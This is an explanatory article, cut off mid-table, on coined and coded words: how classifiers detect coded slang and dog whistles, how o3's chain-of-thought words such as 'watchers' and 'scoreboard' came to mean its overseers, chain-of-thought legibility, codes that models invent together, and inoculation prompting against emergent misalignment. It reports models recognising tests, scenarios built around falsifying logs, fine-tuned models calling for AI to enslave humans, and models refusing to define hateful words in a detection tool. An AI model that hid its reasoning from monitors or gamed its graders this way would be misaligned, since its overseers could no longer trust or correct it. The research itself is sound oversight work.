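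Lowering the threshold to 65% would catch all five posts, but at a probability of 67%, one alarm in three is false.

The multiplication assumes that if someone already knew whether "velt" was approving, reading one sentence would not help them predict the others. Five copies of the same advertisement break this assumption and count as only one clue, so the probability stays at 67%. If the later sentences only partly repeat the first, each might multiply the odds by 1.3 instead of 2. The odds are then 2 × 1.3⁴ = 5.7 to 1, or 85%, which is still below the threshold.

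Dependence between messages can also make the evidence stronger. The two messages about fendles reveal little separately, but together they make the insult obvious. Multiplying their separate odds would not capture this.

The starting odds also matter. If only one new word in a hundred is approving, five independent sentences raise the odds from 1 to 99 to 32 to 99, or a probability of 24%. A system that pools evidence but ignores how rare such words are would raise many false alarms.

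### Coded language on social media

Tests of coded language usually report precision, the share of flagged items that are coded, and recall, the share of coded items that the system flags. A system that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision.

For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. Two trained annotators marked every coded expression and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers then tested how well three large language models detected these expressions, with and without a taxonomy in the prompt. The taxonomy sorts coded expressions into 11 classes by how they hide their meaning.

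The table shows each model's results without and then with the taxonomy. Accuracy is the share of posts the model correctly labelled as coded or not. Recall and precision refer to individual expressions.

| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 48.3% → 62.3% | 79.1% → 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 61.8% → 66.0% | 74.6% → 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% → 82.8% | 53.4% → 58.9% | 68.3% → 71.3% |

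Even with the taxonomy, the models missed more than a third of the coded expressions in each case. An incomplete taxonomy could also be worse than none, as GPT-5.4 was less accurate with two of four older taxonomies than without one.

The researchers tested two older kinds of classifier, which learn from counts of words or letter sequences, on posts found with different search keywords than the training posts. The classifiers therefore could not rely on having seen the same terms, and they reached only about 68% accuracy. Labelling every post as uncoded would have been right 55% of the time.

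These scores probably overstate how well all the systems work. The researchers deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms, which are much rarer in an ordinary feed. Many of the expressions were also already in wide use, so they may have been in the language models' pretraining data. The models did worse on 800 Chinese reviews, where GPT-5.4's accuracy was 58.3% without the taxonomy and 70.0% with it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a separate test on Chinese reviews, in which no model had both the best precision and the best recall.

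### Extremist forums and political code words

Finding a coded word is easier than explaining it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums, one white supremacist and the other misogynist. Specialists in the groups' language judged whether each of 3,050 candidate words per forum would make them more likely to think its user belonged to the group. They accepted 399 words from the white supremacist forum and 1,401 from the misogynist one.

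Llama 3.3, the best of seven models, identified these words with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 64.4% on the first forum and 80.0% on the second, a misogynist forum. Much of the difference arose because the misogynist forum's users often build new words from a few familiar parts. Without words of that type, the forum's score fell to 71.0%.

The researchers also had Llama 3.3 define words from both forums. With no example posts and only a general explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the misogynist forum's words correctly. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. With ten posts, it defined 73.5% of the white supremacist forum's words correctly, perhaps because that group relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning is hard to guess from a sentence.

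More examples did not always help. For one coded term, all ten posts happened to use the word in its ordinary sense. Models also sometimes refused to define a word because it was hateful, which is a problem in a tool for finding hateful language. When the task was only to identify in-group words, adding posts raised recall but lowered precision. The models may have treated every word in a post as suspicious because the post came from an extremist forum.

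De Kock and colleagues note that developers often remove toxic text from pretraining data so that models won't reproduce it, but this may also make the models worse at recognising it. Further training on posts from both forums raised a smaller classifier's F1 for judging how radical a text is from 56.4% to 60.0%. But such training can only cover words already in use when someone collects the posts.

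Political code words, or dog whistles, are harder still because they convey one message to the general public and another to insiders. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) gave systems a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and measured how many of the rest they found. On 16,000 Reddit posts that each contained a dog whistle, the best system found 56% of the remaining dog whistles, and about one in five of its suggestions was right.

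Dog whistles were much harder to find in ordinary posts. In a collection of 7 million tweets, one version of the system found 60% of them, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct. In a more cautious version, 10% of the suggestions were correct, but it found only 1.5% of the dog whistles. It first used a hate-speech classifier to discard posts that looked harmless, which tended to remove the subtle expressions it was looking for and leave the most explicit slurs. Recent dog whistles were also harder to find than old ones. The test used small language models that are now old, so current models would probably do better.

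Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) found in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that heavier disguise makes a message harder to detect but also harder to understand, which limits how much a writer can disguise it.

### Youth slang

The meaning of young people's slang can depend heavily on tone. "Let him cook" may sincerely praise a skilled player or mock a bad one. Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 such expressions and compared 24 people aged 11 to 14 with 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models.

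| | Basic meaning | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 11–14 | 98% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 35% |
| Four models | 58–68% | 33–42% |

The models matched the moderators at recognising harmful uses, but neither group did well. The comparison favours the young participants because people their age helped to define the correct answers. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. They also received each expression without the surrounding conversation, which makes it hard to judge a phrase whose tone depends on what came before.

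Training labels may add to the problem. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) argues that because adults labelled the training data, classifiers can overlook language that young people find hurtful. This argument was the motivation for the study, not one of its results.

Of these tests, the one on youth slang comes closest to measuring whether a system notices approval or contempt. The others mostly test whether a system detects a word's hidden meaning. A word like "plurk" could go undetected in those tests because it openly refers to a digging tool, even after hostile passages have made readers dislike it.

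### Reading the whole exchange

One possible fix is to give the classifier the whole conversation. It would then receive the definition of "fendle" along with the insult, and it could combine weak clues from several messages.

Some systems already consider earlier messages when checking for harm. According to *TRACE* (2026), Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 scores individual messages as released, so the researchers adapted it to judge the latest message in light of the full conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), however, says Llama Guard already takes earlier messages into account. The descriptions may differ because developers can pass it different amounts of the conversation. Another system, *THRD* (2026), reviews the conversation for signs of a harmful aim and also checks each answer after the model has sent it. If an answer looks risky, the system becomes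 more cautious at the next turn.

Results on artificial conversations can be misleading. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a small version of Llama Guard 3 separated harmful from harmless program-generated conversations almost perfectly. On conversations written by people, its AUC fell to 0.695 (guessing gives 0.5). A newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, reached 0.997 on the same conversations. Giving a classifier more text therefore does not guarantee that it will classify well, but a well-trained one can use the extra text.

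None of these results is specifically about coined words. Reading the whole conversation also takes more computation. In a conversation of 20 messages, a classifier that rereads the conversation after each message processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages instead of 20, unless it can reuse its earlier work.

Giving a classifier more of the conversation does not help if the word was never defined there. The chatbot may have learned the word through fine-tuning, or from a trained embedding, as in neologism learning. The classifier then receives the word and the chatbot's answer, but not the examples that gave the word its meaning. Pooling evidence across users' conversations would catch more of these cases, but would reduce users' privacy.

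### Inferring meaning from use

Another reply is that large language models can often work out a new word's meaning from context, so a classifier built on one need not have been trained on the word. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested this in *KoAGE* on 21 models, using Korean words that came into use between 2008 and 2026. They separated words that appeared before each model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, from later ones. The table gives the averages for the 13 commercial models.

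| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defined the word when given it alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Defined it when given one sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Chose it from four options to fill a gap | 91.1% | 83.3% |

One example sentence nearly tripled the share of later words that the models could define, but they still failed on about two-thirds. They were much better at choosing where a word belonged, even when they could not define it. Similarly, in the Minnow experiments, models found it easier to recognise a suitable sentence for a word than to use or define the word. A classifier may therefore be able to identify the general topic from one message without learning what the word means.

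Carpenter and colleagues tested how well language models can screen posts by inferring the meaning of unfamiliar slang. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 about other things, all containing ambiguous slang, and replaced the slang with names that have no connection to drugs. On average, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 58.7% of the opioid tweets, and 98.1% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. Their accuracy averaged 78.4%, compared with 90% to 100% with the original slang.

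The models often recognised the subject from the rest of the tweet, but missed about 33 of the 80 opioid tweets. The replacement names already had other meanings, which may have misled the models, and a word with no existing meaning might have given different results. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a detector does not have to catch every use. A few correct detections can alert people to a new term, and they can then search for its other uses.

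### The cost of false alarms

Most new words are harmless, so a detector that treats unfamiliar words as suspicious will burden the people who coin the most new words, including teenagers and minority communities.

A small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 posts in 100,000 use a new word to hide something harmful, and a detector catches 59% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It catches 295 harmful posts and flags 995 innocent ones:

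precision = 295 / (295 + 995) = 23%

The 98.1% precision in the test with replaced slang was measured on a set where half the tweets were about opioids, so it would not carry over to an ordinary feed. Classifiers can still do well when harmful uses are rare, at least for established slang. Among the 5,895 tweets with the word for heroin, GPT-5 flagged 30, including 25 of the 28 that were about opioids. The human annotator had marked the other five flagged tweets as unclear.

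Classifiers may make more errors on some groups' slang than on others'. Mehta and Giunchiglia report a 23% higher rate of false alarms for slang variants common among young people from minorities, though they tested only 100 expressions. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on 1,024 sentences with queer slang and found that they understood it less well than people did. The models did even worse without the surrounding sentence or a note about the kind of language involved, and a moderation system that receives an isolated phrase lacks both.

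Correctly detecting coded language can also cause harm. People sometimes use it to discuss a sensitive subject safely, and Sasse and colleagues warn that a system for uncovering it could expose activists or marginalised groups. They want people to review what their system finds. Firoozfar and colleagues point out that knowing how a word hides its meaning does not reveal why someone used it. They consider their taxonomy suitable for a first screening but not for automatic enforcement. Carpenter and colleagues oppose using their system to censor or profile individuals at all. They support using it only to track trends across a population, where a mistake about one post matters much less.

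## Words that models coin in their reasoning and with each other

Models also develop their own vocabulary. Reasoning models do this in their chain of thought, the text they write before they answer, and groups of models do it when they have to coordinate. Developers search chains of thought for signs of cheating or deception, and can miss these signs if a familiar word has changed its meaning.

### How three words changed in o3

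Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* how words changed their meaning in this way in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before its safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that scored well. As this training went on, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common in o3's chain of thought and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing the model.

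The researchers compared checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, on the same five test scenarios. In one scenario, the model records values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. In another, it fills in a survey about the powers it would like and must then send a copy of its answers to a safety board that can refuse them. The others are an impossible coding task, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a quiz on which a high score blocks the model's release.

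For each use of a word, they recorded whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario's story. For example, a scoreboard showing points in the prisoner's dilemma is inside the story, while one rating the model's honesty is outside it. Schoen says in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that a language model made these judgements. The words were rare at early checkpoints. They were more common at later checkpoints, and a larger share of their uses referred to something outside the story.

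Counting both changes matters, as these invented figures for "scoreboard" show:

| Checkpoint | Uses per million tokens | Share outside the story | Outside uses per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Late | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The word appears five times as often at the late checkpoint, but it refers to an outside overseer 20 times as often, so counting only the word would miss most of the change.

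The scenarios were the same for each checkpoint, so they cannot explain the difference. Longer reasoning does not explain it well either, because in the log scenario the model wrote more and more about oversight while its reasoning hardly changed in length. But all the scenarios give a model some reason to think about being graded or caught, so the counts do not show how often o3 used these words in ordinary work.

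### Words that don't stand out

Some of o3's odd vocabulary is easy to find. The researchers compared how often each word occurred in the chain of thought and in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web:

overuse = frequency in the chain of thought / frequency in web text

This picks out words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow". According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay by the blogger 1a3orn, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning as in web text.

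"Watchers" and "scoreboard" were harder to find, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot them. A model can mildly overuse a word for many reasons, including the subject of the task, and a frequency count doesn't show what the word refers to. The sentences also look normal, so a reader who sees that "the watchers" will compare two answers may assume that the watchers are characters in the scenario. A search for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss that sentence, just as a word list misses coded slang.

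Manual review is also too slow for the longest chains of thought. In the interview, Schoen refers to a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a single attempt produced about 100 million tokens of reasoning. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it would take

100,000,000 × 0.75 / 250 = 300,000 minutes

or 5,000 hours, which is about two and a half years of full-time work.

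A proper name also seems to have become a general label, as "hoover" has for vacuum cleaners in Britain. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly worked out that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a factual mistake, because the o3 checkpoints they studied used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, and used it more often than "OpenAI".

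An overseer who read this literally would think the model had a false belief about who built the test, and would miss the more important fact that it had recognised a test at all. The model also used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and did the same with "reward", "grade" and "score". In some scenarios the researchers could not determine whether the model thought it was in a safety test, even though they had its entire chain of thought.

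### Is the reasoning readable?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often reasoned in a mix of nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, then gave a clear answer. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Reasoning became less readable on harder questions and in larger models of the same kind. When the researcher cut the reasoning off where it became unreadable, accuracy fell by 53%.

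The result for R1, at least, was largely an artefact. The researcher, who posts as Jozdien, had run R1, an open model, through a commercial provider. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code and a different provider in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both times, GPT-4o graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to less readable text.

| | Original provider | Second provider |
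|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the second provider, the reasoning for every answer scored 5 or lower. Accuracy improved most on questions where the original reasoning had been gibberish, which suggests that the first provider had set the model up badly. Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims.

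Jozdien still thinks some models get some use out of text that people cannot read. The 53% drop is weak evidence for this, because cutting off the reasoning also leaves the model less text in which to work out the answer. The rerun covered only R1, so it does not show how readable the other 13 models' reasoning is.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rated reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer the text includes. Suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps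 that lead to 25.

The Google DeepMind researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater. They included only hard questions, since a model may solve an easy one without relying on the written steps. They also included only correct answers, since a model often writes confused text when its reasoning goes wrong. To check the rater, they deliberately damaged good reasoning by encoding the text, swapping in nonsense words or imitating the strange style that earlier work had found in OpenAI's models. These changes cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum.

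The undamaged reasoning of five models scored very well:

| | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

R1's high score agrees with the rerun. A second rater, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, so Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did not favour its own reasoning. The models are now old, and o3 was not among them.

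A perfect legibility score would not rule out words like "watchers". The rater assesses whether a person could follow the text, and a person can follow "the scoreboard will check this" while misunderstanding what the scoreboard is. The rater also grades each chain of thought separately, so it cannot detect that a word meant something else a few checkpoints earlier. Emmons and colleagues designed the ratings as an easy way to detect when reasoning is becoming less readable in general, and they recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

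### Working vocabulary in newer models

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, the model's messages to users can be hard to follow. After a long task, they can contain arrows in place of sentences, labels the model invented during the task and references to reasoning the user never saw.

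To prevent this, the guide suggests the instruction "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". The model should leave such words out of its final summary or introduce them again. Anthropic considers shorthand acceptable between steps of the work but not in text meant for a reader. The guide gives no figures for how often the problem occurs.

Such a label is harmless if the reader can find out what it means. But developers who use Fable 5 receive only a summary of its reasoning, which may leave out the passage that introduced the label. They would then lack the definition, like a classifier that receives "Tom is such a fendle" without the message that defined a fendle.

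In the interview, Schoen reports that the reasoning of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards sometimes has a blank between quotation marks where the last word of a sentence should be. Users have complained that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable get caught up in their own terminology during long tasks. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, quoted in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences.

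### Do the odd words mean anything?

People who have read a lot of this text disagree about why it contains unusual words. Some of the words may carry a meaning that the model uses, some may be by-products of training that don't contribute to the answer, and others may be ordinary human shorthand that few readers know.

1a3orn makes the case that models' compressed reasoning resembles human shorthand, using puzzles given to DeepSeek V3.2 about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces, abbreviated the animals' names and occasionally used a Chinese word. DeepSeek had penalised long reasoning in training, so these changes could be the start of a more compact private language.

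The abbreviations look shorter to people, who count letters, but they didn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and the same is true of "Fish" and "Fs". One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the words written out in full, so the model was probably not inventing a compact code.

Some of the Chinese also contained typos. In one example, the model wrote a meaningless phrase that differs from a common one by a single character, and the wrong and right characters are both pronounced *dào*. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound. A model does not type, so it must have picked up the error from human writing. This is good evidence about where DeepSeek's shorthand came from, but it does not explain o3's strings, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which do not resemble notes that people write.

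Those strings are the best evidence that some coined words are by-products. Saying "disclaim" twice is no more efficient than saying it once, and nostalgebraist describes a chain of thought that repeated a 14-word phrase 14 times. Schoen guesses in the interview that such words begin as repetition and sometimes become useful to the model later. He estimates that they make good sense about a third of the time. The model used them more often on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, than in safety tests, so it was probably not using them mainly to hide misconduct.

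Schoen also reports that the extreme repetition appeared almost entirely after safety training, whereas words in o3's reasoning were already changing meaning before it. The repetition and the changes in meaning therefore seem to have different causes, so evidence that "disclaim disclaim" is useless is only weak evidence that "watchers" is too.

The case that these words mean something is strongest for "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", because their uses increasingly refer to the same kind of thing. The case is less clear for "illusions", which Schoen could not reduce to one definition. He finds it easiest to understand when it is close to ordinary English, as in creating an illusion of passing a test, but points out that this may reflect a reader's bias toward familiar uses. Even a consistent meaning does not prove that a word affects what the model does next.

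Asking a model what its coined words mean does not help much. Gemma could describe the words that researchers had trained into it, but Schoen says that one of OpenAI's models does not recognise its own usage of "illusions" when asked about it in an ordinary conversation. Nostalgebraist takes the models' confusion about these words as some evidence that the words mean little. Schoen replies that the model treats its reasoning and its conversation with a user as separate channels, so it may be able to use a word in one but not the other.

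A variant of plug-in evaluation would be a better test. Researchers could stop the model just after it writes "watchers", replace the word with "graders" in one copy of the text and with an unrelated word such as "gardeners" in another, and have the model continue from each copy many times. If "watchers" means graders, "graders" should change the model's later actions very little, and "gardeners" should change them more. The same test on "disclaim" might show that the model acts the same way whether the word is replaced with any other word or deleted.

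People also disagree about whether reinforcement learning changes vocabulary in this way unless a developer prevents it. Schoen thinks it does, because scoring the final answer does nothing to keep words to their usual meanings. In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, nostalgebraist objects that o3 is the exception. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others, including some more capable than o3, write reasoning much closer to plain English. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's reasoning. If so, the odd words in the GPT-5 models' reasoning are not independent evidence that reinforcement learning has this effect.

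Schoen answers that other companies may have trained their models to write readable reasoning, which can also teach a model to leave things out. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a company did this. As nostalgebraist points out, the argument then fits any result, because odd reasoning is taken as support for it and plain reasoning as a sign of hidden training. Companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing what they trained on and samples of reasoning from several checkpoints.

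1a3orn now accepts that o3's odd words are common, but thinks a new sense of "watchers" is jargon, well short of a new language. Schoen doesn't claim it is a new language. The distinction matters little for oversight, because a single changed word can make a reader misunderstand a sentence about being watched.

### Codes invented in a game

A model's private reasoning only has to work for that model, but two models that share a code have to agree on it. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) studies how models reach agreement, using a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds. In each round, the sender and the receiver both see four objects, drawn from a set of eight that differ in colour, shape and size, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender sends a short string of letters with no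 agreed meaning, the receiver guesses the target, and both then see the right answer.

The number of possible messages is

messages = *V*ᴸ

where *V* is the number of letters available and *L* the length of the message. Five letters in strings of two give 5² = 25 messages. Both models could always see the last 20 rounds in their prompts. In some games each also kept a private notebook, which it rewrote after every round. The table gives average accuracy over the last 50 rounds, where guessing would get 25%.

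| Possible messages | With notebook | Without notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

Eight messages are just enough for eight objects. If the sender uses one message for two objects early on, only one unused message can repair the mistake, and both players have to settle on it. They rarely did, so games went either fairly well or badly from the start. With 25 messages, the players had plenty to spare.

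The players could score well with an ambiguous code. Suppose two objects share a message and the code is otherwise perfect. When one of them is the target, the chance that the other is among the remaining three objects on show is 3/7, and the receiver then has to guess between two. Its accuracy on these objects is

4/7 + (3/7 × 1/2) = 11/14 = 79%

The four visible objects supply the missing information, so someone who intercepted only the messages could not tell the two objects apart, however many rounds they studied.

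Most codes were plain lists that matched whole messages to objects. Most senders used six or fewer different messages for the eight objects. Occasionally a sender used particular letters for particular colours and shapes, which would let an outsider work out messages they had not seen. In the main comparison, players did best when the game published a table of the messages that had worked, scoring 83%. With 27 possible messages, players scored about 65% both with private notebooks and with no notebooks.

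Meanings also changed during these games. Some senders with notebooks reassigned an established message to a different object, which invalidated what the receiver had learned and lowered its accuracy. An observer who had decoded the early rounds would make the same mistakes. The researchers could see the reassignments in the senders' notebooks, but the messages themselves looked no different.

The study used one small model and a tiny world, and ran most settings only once or a few times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The players also had instructions to develop consistent codes, so the results show that models can build a shared code from experience alone, but not that they would do so without being asked.

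### Conventions in larger groups

Words can also spread through a group that has no leader. As Talebirad and colleagues note, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) that groups of language models spontaneously develop shared names for things.

A group of agents can settle on a shared name that no single agent chose. Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs and succeed when both use the same name for an object. If 60 of them say "blick" and 40 say "dax", an agent that says "blick" succeeds in about 60% of its meetings, and one that says "dax" in about 40%. Agents that switch to whichever name has worked better will mostly switch to "blick", which then succeeds even more often. A small early lead, perhaps due to chance, can decide the name for the whole group, and reading one agent's instructions would not reveal where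 the name came from.

A group's language can also become more regular as it passes from one agent to another. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef gave Llama 3 agents an artificial vocabulary in their prompts and had them name objects it didn't include. To do this, an agent has to work out which parts of a word go with which features of an object. At first each word named a whole object, but as new generations of agents learned the language from earlier ones, words began to share meaningful parts. Such a language is easier for a new agent to learn, and probably for a human observer too.

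Agents have also proposed languages outside the laboratory. A May 2026 study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, included 518 posts proposing new languages, which other models could learn from a description. The number of proposals does not measure how many agents adopted any of the languages. If a model can learn a language from its description, an overseer who finds that description can have a model translate the messages. This is much easier than decoding a word like "watchers" that nobody ever defined.

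## A trained token as a safeguard: neologism inoculation prompting

A coined word that users cannot type can help prevent them from triggering a model's bad behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained a new token to stand for a harmful trait, such as recklessness, and attached it to harmful examples during fine-tuning. They then removed the token so that users of the finished model could not type it to bring the trait back.

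### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave far more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports.

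Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. Why such narrow training has such broad effects "remains open", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

### Inoculation prompting

A developer may still want to train on such data, because harmful examples can also teach something useful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed adding an instruction to show the bad trait before each training example. The developer leaves this instruction out when people use the model, and the model then mostly doesn't show the trait.

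In a simple test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

The label probably works because it makes the trait less surprising. Suppose a reckless answer has a probability of 0.001 without a label and 0.2 with one. The likelihood loss, which neologism learning also uses, is then 6.9 without the label and 1.6 with it, so training pushes the model less towards being reckless in general. In support of this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found, in a separate work also called *Inoculation Prompting*, that labels tended to work better if they brought out the trait before training. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not work as a label.

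According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The trouble with an English label

Anyone can type an English label, and doing so can bring back the behavior that inoculation suppressed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as the training data. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten training runs, but when the researchers put the label back, those nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Prompts with similar wording sometimes had the same effect, even when they meant the opposite. A developer who tested such a model only without the label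 could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, improved the method by adding clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the bad trait. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts, so the model was trained directly to behave well when the label is absent. This method, called stratified inoculation prompting, made the bad trait rarer in ordinary use, but the label could still trigger it.

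They also tried adding a secret password to the English label, which a developer could block. When Africa and Holmes tested this version, altered forms of the password often brought the trait back. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a small set of extra weights, which users can't type. But in Africa and Holmes's test on sports advice, this nearly erased the behaviour the model was meant to learn.

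### How the token works

Africa and Holmes first train the token on a frozen model, much as in neologism learning. They use about a thousand matched pairs of answers for each trait. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but only one has the trait, so the token should come to stand for the trait and not the topic. The pairs appear in six kinds of question:

| Form | What the model receives | What it learns to answer |
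|---|---|---|
| Naming | An answer, with a request to name its distinctive behaviour | The token if the answer is reckless, a plain word if it is safe |
| Recognition | An answer, with the question whether it contains the token's trait | Yes or no |
| Comparison | Two answers, with the question which has more of the trait | A or B |
| Counterfactual | A reckless answer and three possible changes | The change that would remove the trait |
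| Description | An answer, with a request to describe the behaviour in a sentence | A sentence with the token if the answer is reckless |
| Directive | A request followed by "Give me a [token] answer" | The reckless answer |

Hewitt and colleagues used only the directive form. In neologism inoculation prompting, the model also has to write the token, so Africa and Holmes train both an input and an output embedding, which together take up about 20 kilobytes. Both start as copies of the embeddings for "thing". Starting from "dangerous" worked worse because an English instruction could then bring the trait back more easily.

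The second step is to fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples. Half contain the bad trait, and their system prompt (the text a developer places before a conversation) consists of the token alone. The other half lack the bad trait and have ordinary prompts. In the main tests, both halves also include some historical background, such as who pioneered a sport. This is the desired trait, which the model should keep.

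Finally, the developer deletes the token's embeddings. If a user types the token's spelling, the tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens, which have no special connection to the trait.

### Results on three models

Africa and Holmes tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The trigger rate is the share of answers to eight unrelated questions that are misaligned when someone types the English label or a close variant. Leakage is how dangerous the model's sports advice is, from 0 to 1, when the prompt contains no request for dangerous advice. Retention is the share of sports answers that include historical background. The table compares models fine-tuned without a label, with an English label (the stratified method) and with the new token.

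| Sports advice | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate, no label | 54.2% | 38.7% | 1.7% |
| Trigger rate, English label | 32.1% | 19.5% | 12.2% |
| Trigger rate, token | 0.1% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Leakage, no label | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Leakage, English label | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Leakage, token | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Retention, English label | 96% | 77% | 49% |
| Retention, token | 99% | 89% | 49% |

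On Qwen, the token almost eliminated misaligned answers to the typed label. On OLMo, the trigger rate was only 1.7% without any inoculation, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The token avoided the increase in that rate that the English label had caused.

OLMo also lost part of the desired trait on other subjects. It included historical background in 27% of its financial answers and 15% of its medical ones, compared with 53% and 58% when Africa and Holmes used an English label with the same examples. The token had probably come to encode some of the desired trait along with the bad one. In OLMo's late layers, the token raised the probability of words that often open a historical account, such as "originated" and "Began".

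Africa and Holmes also tested four other kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the trigger rate with the English label and then with the token. The last row is a score out of 100, and the others are percentages.

| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
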